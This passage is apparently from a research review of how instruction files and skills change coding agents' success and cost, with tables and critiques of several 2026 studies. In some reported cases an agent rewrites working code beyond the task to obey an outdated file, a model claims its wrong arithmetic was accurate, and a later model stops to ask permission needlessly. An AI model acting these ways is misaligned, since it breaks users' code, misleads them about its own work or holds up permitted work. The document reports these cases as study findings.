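| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.5 | 73.0 | 86.6 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.9 | 80.1 | 64.2 | 78.4 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.7 | 74.5 | 74.8 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3 | 83.6 | 50.8 | 76.3 |
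| GLM-Z1-32B | 89.9 | 66.5 | 38.2 | 64.9 |

As in the add-one test, some of these problems would have failed on a second attempt anyway, so the constraints didn't cause all of the loss. Qi and colleagues ran a partial control by padding the maths problems to the length of the constrained prompts without adding any constraints. Six models solved 92.6 to 97.9% of the padded problems, compared with 86.5 to 91.3% with constraints. The constraints themselves therefore lowered each model's success rate by 2.9 to 8.0 percentage points. The control covered only maths, so it isn't clear how much of the larger loss in programming comes from the constraints.

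The loss didn't depend much on how the prompt presented the constraints. Putting them before the problem, or telling the model to prioritize a correct solution, didn't reliably remove the loss. In a separate maths test with 1 to 16 required keywords, most of the loss came with the first five. The results fit the pattern of a silent regression, as the models included more than 94% of the keywords on average but solved only 84% of the problems they had solved before.

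The researchers read 50 failed answers and found two main kinds of error, one of which was faulty reasoning. In one problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 36 and Rani has 46. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been told to write at least 18 sentences in a structured style and avoid the word "metal", worked out all three numbers correctly. It then added them up to 86 instead of 122, and wrote a paragraph saying that its calculations were accurate.

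In other failures, the logic was correct but the answer didn't have the required form. In one problem, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to write a C function called `are_intervals_intersecting`. A constraint required function or variable names to include "close", so the model renamed the function `are_close_intervals_intersecting`. A test that calls the function by its original name would fail. The model could have met both requirements by putting the word in a variable name. A naming instruction could break a coding agent's patch in the same way.

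Qi and colleagues also looked for a cause inside seven of the models. As a model writes, it assigns each earlier token (a word or piece of a word) a weight, called attention, which governs how strongly that token influences the next one. They took the smallest set of tokens that received half of the attention, and measured how heavily the constraints featured in it:

attention score = (|T ∩ S| / |T|) ÷ (|S| / N)

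T is that smallest set, S is the set of constraint tokens, and N is the number of tokens in the whole context. A score of 1 means that the constraints appear in T in proportion to their length, and a score of 2 means they appear twice as often as that. On the maths problems, failed answers had higher scores than successful ones at most points, and the gap widened towards the end. This fits the idea that constraints distract the model but doesn't prove it, because a model that is already going wrong may attend to the constraints more, or awkward constraints may cause both the attention and the failure.

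It isn't certain that this happens with instruction files. The study tested models that have since been superseded. They answered in one go without tools, and the constraints came with the problem and mostly concerned how the answer should look. A coding agent can also run its code and notice a mistake. Among related models, performance fell least in those trained with reinforcement learning on maths, so newer models may be less vulnerable. But the study shows that an instruction can do harm even when it adds no new requirement, which is relevant to lines like "write clear, readable code".

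### Obeying the file against the code

A line such as "Use `print()` for progress messages" is worded as a command, but it often records how the code looked when someone wrote it. If the team later switches to a logging library, the line no longer matches the code but still reads as a command. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xiaonan Xu and Wenjing Wu tested what agents do in this situation.

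The experiment used 40 small Python projects, each with working modules, passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. The instruction file specified one convention, but all the existing code used another. There were 16 kinds of convention, including how to store money and how to signal errors. For each kind, the file's convention and the code's convention were swapped in some projects, so a model's own preferences couldn't decide the result. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each attempted every project twice with an extra sentence that gave the existing code precedence and twice without it, for a total of 320 runs.

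Without the sentence, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the outdated file. Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the file and the existing code in 79 of 80 runs, but it usually followed the file anyway and treated the code as the part that was wrong. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs.

New code in the wrong style doesn't fail tests by itself, and every Claude Code run passed. The failures came from the 20 runs in which Codex CLI rewrote working code to fit the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine existing files. In the kanbanlite project, the existing code defined the columns of a task board as an enumeration (a fixed set of named values) called `Column`. The file asked for plain text constants, so Codex CLI replaced the enumeration. The project's original tests import `Column`, so this rewrite was one of the 17 that failed.

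This is good evidence of cause and effect, because the extra sentence was the only difference between the conditions and no run failed with it. Since Codex CLI attempted each project twice, the 17 failures must come from at least nine projects. If the sentence made no difference, the chance of nine projects all doing better under the same condition would be 0.004. The projects were artificial, though, and the file contradicted the code on every choice the agent had to make. A real file with one outdated line gives an agent less reason to rewrite nine files.

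Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to how the model receives the file and the code. The harness delivers the instruction file as an instruction, while the code reaches the model as tool output. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions, so that text on a malicious web page can't control the agent. The same ranking puts an outdated line in the file above the code it once described. The extra sentence is itself an instruction, so it fits this explanation that adding it raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

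An outdated rule can be worse than no rule. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) tested agents on ten coding conventions where one form is clearly better, such as storing money as whole cents. Agents chose the better form every time when the written standard specified it, 33% of the time with no standard, and never when the standard specified the worse form, even though the existing code used the better one. The experiment scored the form of the code, not whether tests passed.

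Not every outdated line does this much damage. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) tested three real lines that named files or folders that had since moved. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 tried to fix 22 bugs with each line left as it was, corrected or removed, in a total of 732 runs. One line gave a test command for a folder that no longer existed, and the agents used the outdated path in 78 of 80 runs. They still fixed the bug in 79 of those 80, the same number as with the corrected command. Across all three cases, they fixed the bug in 242 of 244 runs with the outdated line and 240 of 244 with the corrected one.

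The difference is probably that a wrong path produces an error, so the agent searches for the right one, while a wrong convention produces no error. Even so, the outdated test command could fail unnoticed. When agents passed its output through another program to shorten it, the shell reported success although no tests had run. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, its first check of the fix tested nothing, though it recovered each time. On harder bugs, a check like that might let a bad patch through, but the bugs in this study were too easy to show it.

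### When following the file costs nothing

Following the file helps when it contains something the agent couldn't work out. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to add an endpoint (an address that returns data) to a small web service. In the main test of written rules, the existing endpoints all used one form, such as numeric identifiers, but the team now wanted the other, such as identifiers stored as text. The agent couldn't have learned this from the code.

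Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol worked under four conditions, with 60 runs in each:

| Guidance in the request | Runs that used the new form and passed the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 |
| A code example | 38 of 60 |
| A written rule that takes precedence over existing code | 59 of 60 |
| The rule and the example | 60 of 60 |

Of these 240 runs, 180 included guidance and 238 passed the hidden tests. Even if both failures were in runs with guidance, only about 1% of those runs would have failed. In a further test, the rule worked equally well from an instruction file, in 60 of 60 runs. In four open-source projects, a rule in the instruction file raised the number of passing runs that used the requested form from 0 to 117 out of 120.

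The tests in the main experiment accepted both forms, so following the rule couldn't cause a failure as replacing `Column` did. The result is therefore better evidence that a rule doesn't distract agents than that its content can't do harm. Agents also nearly always succeeded at the task because it was easy, so the experiment could not reveal a small drop in success on borderline tasks. Still, one clear rule about a real decision seems to lower a capable agent's success rate little or not at all.

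The same study helps to explain the effect of "follow the existing code style". In another part of the study, the request included an instruction to follow the conventions of the existing code, which was inconsistent. Agents copied an unusual form in 96% of runs when three files for the same kind of data used it, but in only 4% when the three files were for a different kind of data. The agents were copying the nearest code. In a bug-fixing task, that code may contain the pattern that caused the bug, and an agent told to match the existing style might keep it. This would explain how a style instruction lowers task success, but nobody has shown that it happens in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

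### Conflicts between instructions

Two sensible instructions can be impossible to follow together. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) gives an example from the open-source project Inkline. One line in its configuration file puts components in `packages/ui/components`, but another tells the agent to create each new component in `packages/components`. The agent has to break one of these instructions, and the task fails if a test checks the folder it didn't choose. The study's automatic check flagged 28 conflicts, and a manual review confirmed 16.

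Models can handle such conflicts well. In a test from *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), five sources each told Qwen3.5-27B to use a different retraining tool. It listed all five, pointed out the conflict and followed the user's current request. Adding more conflicts also had no clear effect. Going from one conflict to three among eight instructions shifted the choices of three model families by 1 to 9 percentage points, and all three confidence intervals included zero.

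An instruction can also conflict with text that the file's author never sees. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Claude Code's system prompt already includes the instruction "Don't add features, refactor code, or make 'improvements' beyond what was asked." If the file adds "handle edge cases," the model receives conflicting instructions about how much work to do.

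That system prompt also makes Zhang and colleagues' refactoring result odder. If their version of Claude Code had a similar prompt, the line they removed only repeated an instruction the agent already had. Perhaps repeating an instruction nearer to the task gives it more effect. The prompt also tells Claude Code not to propose changes to code it hasn't read, which may be why "read the relevant source files" made no difference.

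Some instructions can conflict with the task. Under the instruction "Preserve backward compatibility unless the issue specifically requires breaking changes", the agent must judge what the issue requires. If the bug report is vague, the agent may keep an old behaviour that must change for the hidden tests to pass.

OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.5 warns that, at a high reasoning setting, conflicting instructions or weak stopping criteria can lead to overthinking, unnecessary searching or worse output. OpenAI can see how its models perform across a lot of use, but the guide gives no figures to support the warning. It is therefore still an inference that conflicting instructions can make a coding task fail.

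### Why a prohibition might be safer

Zhang and colleagues explain the apparent advantage of prohibitions by analogy with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. Designers sometimes add bonus rewards to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping, but a badly chosen bonus can teach the agent the wrong behaviour.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), illustrates this with a bicycle. The bicycle loses 1 point for every move and gains 100 for reaching the goal. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now gains 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back. It can score more by doing this forever than by reaching the goal. Something similar happened in a 1998 experiment, when a simulated bicycle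 learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

The slides present a paper by Ng, Harada and Russell from 1999, also called *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, which proved what kind of bonus avoids the problem. It must have the form

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count, and the potential Φ gives each state a number, such as a measure of how close it is to the goal. In the bicycle example γ is 1, so a move forward that earns 3 extra points costs 3 extra points on the way back. Going forward and back then earns −2 in total, exactly as it did with no bonus.

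A bonus of this form doesn't change the best behaviour. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The bonus changes this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). It subtracts the same amount from every action in a given state, so the best action stays the same. Any other form of bonus may change the best behaviour, unless one assumes more about the task.

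Zhang and colleagues treat an instruction as a kind of bonus. They argue that "write clear code" always pushes in the same direction and can distort behaviour, while an instruction that depends on the agent's situation is safer. They consider prohibitions safer too, because these take effect "only when the agent is about to err". This uses the theorem loosely, since the theorem requires that the bonus cancel out on a round trip. The bicycle's bonus also depended on its situation, because it rewarded only moves towards the goal, and it still ruined the result.

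A simpler argument for prohibitions doesn't need the theorem. If a penalty applies only to actions the best strategy never takes, that strategy's reward stays the same and no other strategy's reward rises, so the best strategy remains the best. "Do not refactor unrelated code" resembles such a penalty when the right fix needs no refactoring. By contrast, a reward for reading test files can make a strategy that reads more but solves fewer tasks earn more than the best one. The argument for prohibitions fails when the right fix needs the prohibited action, as it might with "do not install new dependencies".

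A prohibition may lower task success even if the agent would have obeyed it anyway. An instruction file doesn't change any rewards, but the model reads the whole file on every task, including the prohibitions that don't matter. Qi and colleagues found that models failed problems they had otherwise solved after reading constraints that they already met, some of which were prohibitions, such as not using a particular word.

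Zhang and colleagues call the analogy a metaphor rather than a theory, but they drew three predictions from it. They expected instructions that depend on the situation to work better than constant ones. The file of process instructions did beat the files on style and architecture, but the difference could be due to chance. They also expected the harm from constant instructions to build up until success dropped, but they saw no decline with up to 50 instructions. Finally, they expected the combined effect of two instructions to equal the sum of their separate effects. This held to within ten percentage points for three of the five pairs they tried.

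## What happens when instructions are combined in one file

Instructions in a file affect each other, so a team can't test them one at a time and add up the results. An instruction that does harm alone may do none next to another. Studies of whole files mostly find little or no change in the success rate. Perhaps the instructions don't matter much, or perhaps helpful and harmful ones cancel out, and few of the experiments can distinguish between these explanations.

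### Why the effects of single lines don't add up

When two instructions overlap, deleting either one may change nothing, while deleting both causes tasks to fail. One instruction can also limit the damage from another, as when a line about small changes keeps "Handle edge cases" from producing too broad a patch. If two instructions each cause the same task to fail on their own, including both still causes only that one failure.

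Zhang and colleagues looked for such effects in five pairs, drawn at random from different categories of their 18 instructions. Claude Code attempted the same 35 tasks with neither instruction, with each one alone, and with both. If the effects simply add up, the success rates should satisfy

P(A and B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(neither)

In Pair 1, the agent solved 71.4% of the tasks with neither instruction. Instruction A alone lowered this to 54.3%, a loss of 17.1 points, and instruction B alone lowered it to 65.7%, a loss of 5.7 points. If the losses added up, the agent would have solved 48.6% with both instructions, but it solved 71.4%, the same as with neither. Someone who tested A alone would therefore have deleted it, even though a test of the pair would have shown nothing wrong.

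Here are all five pairs, as numbers of tasks solved out of 35:

| Pair | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Additive prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 23 | 27 | −4 |
| 1 | 25 | 19 | 23 | 25 | 17 | +8 |
| 2 | 25 | 23 | 24 | 24 | 22 | +2 |
| 3 | 26 | 22 | 24 | 19 | 20 | −1 |
| 4 | 26 | 28 | 21 | 22 | 23 | −1 |

Zhang and colleagues describe Pair 1 as compensation, where one instruction makes up for the other's damage, and Pair 0 as interference, where two slightly helpful instructions do harm together. Chance could also explain both. In the leave-one-out runs on these tasks, changing one instruction flipped six to eleven tasks, so the difference between two runs is typically off by about three tasks. Each figure in the last column compares two such differences, so its typical error is about four tasks. The five figures have a root mean square (a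 typical size that gives more weight to large values) of 4.1 tasks, about what we would expect if every pair were perfectly additive.

A gap of eight tasks, as in Pair 1, would then arise by chance in about one pair in 20, so more than a fifth of experiments with five pairs would have at least one. The gap would be stronger evidence if the agent's totals usually vary as little as they did in the five runs with neither instruction. Compensation is plausible, but this experiment hardly establishes it.

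Adding up leave-one-out results is even less reliable. The 18 changes add up to a predicted loss of five of the 35 tasks for the whole file. But all 18 are compared with the same run of the full file, so if the agent had solved one more task in that run, the prediction would have been a gain of 13.

### Does any file help?

In their first experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared seven kinds of instruction file with no file on the 58 discriminative tasks, with one attempt per task in each condition:

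| File | Success rate | Tasks gained / lost compared with no file | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | | |
| Random community files | 63.8% | 12 / 4 | 0.077 |
| Hand-written good practice | 63.8% | 14 / 6 | 0.115 |
| Community files with the most stars | 60.3% | 18 / 12 | 0.361 |
| Files for a different kind of programming | 58.6% | 15 / 10 | 0.424 |
| Files for the same kind of programming | 56.9% | 11 / 7 | 0.481 |
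| Most-starred files with the sentences shuffled | 56.9% | 13 / 9 | 0.523 |
| CLAUDE.md files in their original format | 56.9% | 15 / 11 | 0.556 |

The files' content seemed to matter little. Random files did as well as the hand-written one, and advice for the wrong kind of programming, such as React rules for a Python task, did slightly better than advice for the right kind. Zhang and colleagues propose a priming hypothesis, in which the mere presence of structured instructions makes the model work more carefully. They cite earlier research in which irrelevant prompts worked as well as relevant ones.

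No single file differed significantly from no file, so their case rests on all seven doing better. If the seven comparisons were independent coin tosses, this would happen with probability (1/2)⁷, or 0.008. But all seven use the same 58 runs without a file, so a bad pass there would make every file look good. If no file has any effect, the experiment is eight passes by the same agent, each equally likely to come last. The pass without a file then comes last with probability 1/8, or 0.125 (ignoring ties), which is 16 times the reported p-value and not significant.

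The pass without a file does seem to have been a bad one. In Zhang and colleagues' second experiment, the agent solved 35 of the same 58 tasks (60.3%) with no file, compared with 29 in the earlier pass. The seven kinds of file averaged 59.6%. Against the second baseline, two would have come out ahead, one level and four behind. They describe the 60.3% as an average over three passes, although their total of 19 conditions seems to allow for only one. Pooling all the runs without a file gives a baseline of 58% if the second experiment had three passes, or 55% if it had one. This reduces the average advantage of a file from almost ten points to between two and four.

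On the 35 tasks of the pair experiment, the advantage disappears. The agent solved 65.7% of them with the full file of 18 instructions, but between 68.6% and 74.3% in its five passes with no instructions. This isn't good evidence of harm, since one of the six passes had to come last. But if adding any file, whatever its contents, raised the solve rate by ten points or more, the pass with the full file should have come out ahead.

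Zhang and colleagues suggest testing the priming hypothesis with a minimal file, such as the single sentence "follow best practices". A long file about something irrelevant would also be a good test. Yang and Fan (2026) ran one in *Signal or Noise?* using skills, which are folders of instructions for a single procedure. They put the main text of 31 public web development skills directly into the prompt, as if it were an instruction file, and used a skill of the same length but irrelevant to the project as a control. The irrelevant skill lowered the share of tasks solved within two attempts, averaged over three repeats, by 3.5 points for Qwen3 Coder 30B, 3.3 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.6 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 0.2 for GPT-5.1. The last two drops could easily be chance, but no model showed the improvement that the priming hypothesis predicts.

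Claude Opus 4.6 may respond differently from these models, so the hypothesis could still be true of the agent that Zhang and colleagues tested. They also cite a report by Arize AI that repeatedly optimising another agent's rules raised that agent's accuracy by more than 15%. This result fits the claim that files can help, but it presumably also means that the content of the rules matters.

### Do longer files do worse?

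In the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the agent 0, 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 50 instructions, drawing three random samples at each size above zero. The average success rate stayed between 59% and 67%, and was highest with 50 instructions, at 66.7%. The differences between conditions were not statistically significant (Cochran's Q test, p = 0.227).

The samples varied most when the file had only one line. Success rates then differed by up to 17 points, or about ten tasks, depending on which instruction the researchers had drawn. Chance alone would usually produce a smaller gap of five to seven tasks between the best and worst of three passes, judging by how often tasks flipped in the first experiment. Some instructions may therefore have large effects that average out in bigger samples, but the evidence is weak because the researchers singled out the most variable size after seeing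 the results.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the harm from individual instructions partly cancels out in a large file. They contrast the stable results here with the broken tasks in their add-one test, but noise could explain most of the broken tasks, so there may have been little harm to cancel. The harm also didn't cancel in Pair 3, where the agent lost four tasks with one instruction, two with the other, and seven with both.

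A harmful line may do as much damage in a long file as in a short one. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, found no sign that agents pay less attention to a line when the file is longer. The study covered 1,650 sessions, most with Claude Code and Sonnet 4.6. The file told the agent to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`, which no agent wrote without being told to. In the main set of sessions, the share of functions with the comment was 60.0% when the file had 25 lines, 65.2% with 100, 67.7% with 250 and 64.0% with 500.

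Moving the instruction within the file or splitting the instructions over several files made no detectable difference, though the tests could have missed effects smaller than about six points. Compliance was 64.1% even with a second file that told the agent not to write such comments inside functions, and 63.7% without it. A Bayesian analysis favoured "no effect" by between 10 and 20 to one for both file size and conflicting instructions.

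McMillan measured whether the agent obeyed one trivial instruction, not whether it completed its tasks. Still, if agents follow a line about as often in a file of 500 lines as in one of 25, a long file doesn't protect them from a bad line. Within a session, however, the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% for each further function the agent wrote. McMillan noticed this pattern only after collecting the data, and it was strong on one task and absent on another.

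More kinds of instruction don't reliably help either. In *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026) divided instructions into five categories and tried all 31 possible combinations. For each combination, an agent wrote an AGENTS.md for each of five small Python libraries, then tried to rebuild the library from that file alone. GPT-5.4 produced a library that passed all the original tests in about 20 of 155 attempts, and Gemma 4 never did. The best-performing combinations had one, two or three categories.

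The category on implementation details, such as algorithms and design patterns, stands out. Of the 80 GPT-5.4 libraries whose file included it, 5 passed every test, compared with about 15 of the 75 whose file left it out. If this were the only category, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, but finding one among five categories is much less surprising. Each combination had only one run, and an agent wrote each file from scratch, so the files differed in more than their categories. Polandra and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

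### What whole files do to success and cost

The broadest test of real instruction files comes from Gloaguen and colleagues. These are their four agents' success rates on the 300 SWE-bench tasks, which come from a subset called SWE-bench Lite, and on the 138 newer ones:

| Model | Lite, no file | Lite, generated file | Newer tasks, no file | Newer tasks, generated file | Newer tasks, developers' file |
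|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9% | 58.7% | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 54.4% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7% | 47.6% | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1% | 32.4% | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

Model-generated files lowered the success rate by about half a point on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.87) and by about two points on the newer tasks (p = 0.37). The developers' own files raised it by 2.4 points (p = 0.21). None of these changes is statistically significant. The developers' files beat the generated ones by an average of 4.2 points (p = 0.038), but this was one of four comparisons, and the difference would not be significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

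The effect on cost is much clearer. Generated files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the newer tasks, and the developers' files raised it by about 20%. All three increases are statistically significant.

The wording of the main finding has softened over time. According to McMillan, an early version of the paper reported that instruction files tend to reduce task success. A workshop abstract by Gloaguen and colleagues reports "no improvement", and the revised paper reports that the files do not generally improve success. Claims that the study proves instruction files make agents fail rely on the early wording.

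Gloaguen and colleagues also removed one section at a time from the generated files and reran GPT-5.2. Without the overview of the code base, its success rate fell by 5.8 points on the newer tasks but only 0.2 points on SWE-bench Lite. Without the section on tools, it fell by 4.4 points on the newer tasks and 0.7 on SWE-bench Lite. Without the section on testing, it fell by 1.5 points on the newer tasks but rose by 3.4 on SWE-bench Lite. None of these changes was statistically significant, so each section may have little effect, but the results are also consistent with effects of a few points in either direction.

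How much a line helps also depends on what else the agent can read. When the researchers deleted the projects' other documentation, generated files raised success by 2.7% on average for the three agents they tested, and did better than the developers' files. Much of a generated file probably repeats what the agent could find in the documentation.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* gives similar results for more recent models. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted real changes from three Python projects. They had no instruction file, the full file in the prompt, or a set of topic files to open when needed. They attempted the changes three times in each condition, for 288 scored runs. Claude Code passed 24 of 45 runs with no file, 25 of 45 with the full file, and 25 of 45 with topic files. Codex passed 30, 29 and 27 of 51 in the same conditions.

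According to the study, this limits any effect to less than 10 points for Claude Code and less than 15 for Codex. Those limits look too tight, because on most tasks each agent either always succeeded or always failed, so a file had little room to change the results. In the study's own simulation, the design detected even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time.

The study also examined failures where the agent had come close to passing, and found that each involved a mistake in design or detail that no fact in an instruction file would have prevented. On one of these tasks, Claude Code passed two of three attempts with no file, one of three with the full file and none of three with the topic files. This fits the idea that extra text can hurt on a borderline task, but it comes from nine runs of one task.

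*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is often contrasted with the work of Gloaguen and colleagues because it found that the files save time. Codex recreated small changes from ten projects, with and without each project's AGENTS.md. The file reduced the runtime and cut the median amount of text the model produced by 16.58%. Lulla and colleagues looked through 50 of the tasks to confirm that the agent had made a serious attempt, but they didn't test whether the code worked. A faster run might therefore mean that the agent knew where to look, or that it skipped a necessary check.

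The two-agent study suggests that these findings differ partly because one team used Codex and the other Claude. That can't fully explain the difference, since Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex and found that Codex's costs rose. The choice of tasks may matter more. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of at most 100 lines in at most five files, from projects whose AGENTS.md described the project, its structure and its conventions. For a small change, finding the code to edit is probably a large part of the work.

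### Skills that make tasks worse

Researchers have tested skills on more tasks than instruction files, and the average results vary between studies. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 87 tasks with 18 combinations of model and harness, three times each with and without expert-selected skills. Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) found only a small average gain over 607 tasks, and Yang and Fan found losses of 1.3 to 4.2 points for their four models. The tasks in *SkillsBench* often need specialist knowledge, such as how to process scientific data. Its software engineering tasks showed a smaller gain of 11.6 points.

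Scores in *SkillsBench* rose by 16.6 points overall but fell on 13 of the 87 tasks. The two largest drops were 7.4 points each, a net loss of four successes in 54 pairs of runs, which could easily be chance. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports larger losses in an earlier version of the benchmark. Scores there fell on 16 of 84 tasks, by as much as 39.3 points where the model already did well and the skill introduced conflicting guidance. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) found a loss in 87 of 947 comparisons despite a positive average. Some of those losses came from unstable runs, but in others the agent read the skill and then skipped a check or gave an incomplete answer.

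Li and colleagues read through failed runs and found skills that prescribed a needlessly heavy procedure or replaced a better method the model would have chosen itself. The number of skills may matter too. Tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points, those with two or three gained 19.0, and those with four or more gained 10.1. This could mean that skills interfere with each other, but nobody assigned the number of skills at random, and tasks that call for four or more may be harder to help with. Li and colleagues leave how skills combine to future research.

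In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 on two skill benchmarks and confirmed 125 cases in which it failed a task with one skill but solved it with another skill or with none. In 38 of these, the comparison was with no skill. Most of the skills looked relevant to the task. In 86 cases, the agent got a required part of the task wrong or left it out, for example by using the wrong output format. In another 182 cases, it solved the task but much less efficiently, most often because the skill made it follow an excessive procedure.

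These numbers don't show how common such failures are, because Dong and colleagues deliberately searched for them among thousands of possible comparisons. They also compared single runs, so some of the failures may be ordinary variation between runs, even though they inspected each case by hand.

Yang and Fan describe a case where the path to failure is clear. Claude Sonnet 4 had to build a form with the heading "Create Blog", and at first it put the same words on the submit button. The test looked for that text, found it twice and failed. Without a skill, the model renamed the button "Submit" on its second attempt and passed. With a skill that recommended naming buttons after what they do, which is sensible advice but ruled out this easiest fix, it chose "Create Blog Post". The new label still contained "Create Blog", so the test failed again and the model couldn't go on to the later tasks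 in the project.

Yang and Fan also tested removing parts of the skill in five skill-project pairings where the skill had helped. With Sonnet 4 excluded, the whole skill raised success by 6.1 points. Removing the positive rules lowered success by 4.6 points, removing the warnings about what not to do lowered it by 6.1, and removing the example code lowered it by 4.2. These drops add up to 14.9 points, more than twice the gain from the whole skill.

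Perhaps the parts depend on each other, so that removing any one removes most of the benefit. But the researchers chose these pairings because the full skill had done well, then compared each shortened version with those same runs. Any luck in those runs makes every part look more valuable than it is. The same problem weakens their finding that warnings were the most reliable part of a skill, which would otherwise support the case for prohibitions.

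### How a near-zero average can hide a harmful line

Suppose an agent solves 70 of 100 tasks without an instruction file. Someone then adds a file with two lines. The first gives the right test command, which lets the agent solve six more tasks. The second, "Handle edge cases," makes it fail six that it solved before. The agent still solves 70, so comparing results with and without the file shows no effect. Deleting the second line would raise the total to 76, but the comparison doesn't show this.

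In pair 4, a helpful instruction may have hidden part of the harm from another. The agent completed two more tasks with one instruction alone, five fewer with the other alone, and four fewer with both. Each number comes from a single pass.

Averages over several agents can hide effects in the same way. In Yang and Fan's five pairings, the example code in a skill changed success by an average of −0.7 points across four models, but it raised success by 8.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and lowered it by 15.3 for Sonnet 4. The average would have misled a team that used only Sonnet 4.

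Counting the tasks that flipped doesn't solve the problem. With the most-starred community files, Zhang and colleagues' agent gained 18 tasks and lost 12. These 30 flips could all be noise rather than strong effects in both directions, because two identical passes over 58 borderline tasks can be expected to differ on up to 29 of them.

A line can also be useful without changing the success rate. In the two-agent study, the file for the opshin project included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.44 times per task instead of 3.67, and its average time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. This was an exploratory result on five tasks (p = 0.125), but it is plausible that the warning led to fewer full runs and saved time. A team that deleted the file because it didn't improve the success rate would probably lose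 that time saving.

So a near-zero average effect is equally consistent with a file of harmless lines and a file with a few strong lines whose effects offset each other. A neutral result for the whole file therefore does little to confirm or rule out strongly harmful lines. The evidence that ordinary files contain them still comes mainly from tests of single instructions.

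## Why the same instruction affects different models differently

Zhang and colleagues' results for Claude Opus 4.6 may not carry over to newer models, because an instruction's effect depends on what the model would have done without it. In Yang and Fan's tests, for instance, the example code in skills helped one model and hurt another.

A rough formula helps to explain this:

change in success rate ≈ (c − h) × b

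Here h is the share of tasks on which the model does what the instruction asks without being told, and c is the share on which it does so with the instruction. The benefit b is how much that behaviour changes the chance of solving a task.

As a hypothetical example, suppose running the tests raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points. An older model runs them on 40% of tasks unprompted and on 90% when given the instruction "Run the tests before you finish", so the instruction raises its success rate by 5 points. A newer model runs them on 95% of tasks unprompted and on all of them with the instruction, so its success rate rises by only half a point.

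An instruction can also do more harm when a model follows it more closely. Suppose "Handle edge cases" leads to wider patches, and a wider patch lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points. If a model widens 10% of its patches without the instruction and 30% with it, its success rate falls by 2 points. A model that starts at the same 10% but follows the instruction more closely might widen 80%, and its success rate would fall by 7 points. This calculation leaves out any harm from just having the instruction in the prompt, which Qi and colleagues found can also lower success.

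### Habits that disappear and habits that appear

Developers often add an instruction to correct a habit that the next model doesn't have. Provencher, writing as a member of OpenAI's Codex team, says in *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* that earlier models needed encouragement to run tests. GPT-6 Astra runs them unprompted, so the same instruction can now cause unnecessary testing. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* suggests an instruction to limit testing on small changes.

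The instruction "Be concise" can also become outdated. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* says that GPT-5.6 is usually more concise than GPT-5.5, so the instruction may be unnecessary and can make answers too brief. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* also recommends reconsidering it, because GPT-6.2 Astra is more concise than earlier models. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* recommends replacing prompts that tell a model to reason step by step with simpler prompts and a built-in reasoning setting. It warns that elaborate techniques designed for older models may lead to over-analysis.

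Some instructions only repeat information the model already has. For example, OpenAI advised developers to drop the current date from GPT-5.5 prompts for this reason. Such a line probably does little harm beyond taking up space.

New models can also behave differently from earlier ones. GPT-5.6 could be proactive, so OpenAI recommended specifying which actions need the user's approval. It also recommended saying so only once, because repeating "ask first" could lead to needless requests. GPT-6 Astra is more likely to stop and ask than GPT-5.6 was. Provencher warns that strong wording written to restrain an earlier model may make Astra stop when the user would have been happy for it to continue.

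OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better at following instructions and "more sensitive" to those in skills and files such as AGENTS.md. Unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill may make the model pause early. OpenAI therefore strongly recommends checking these files for instructions that could affect its behaviour.

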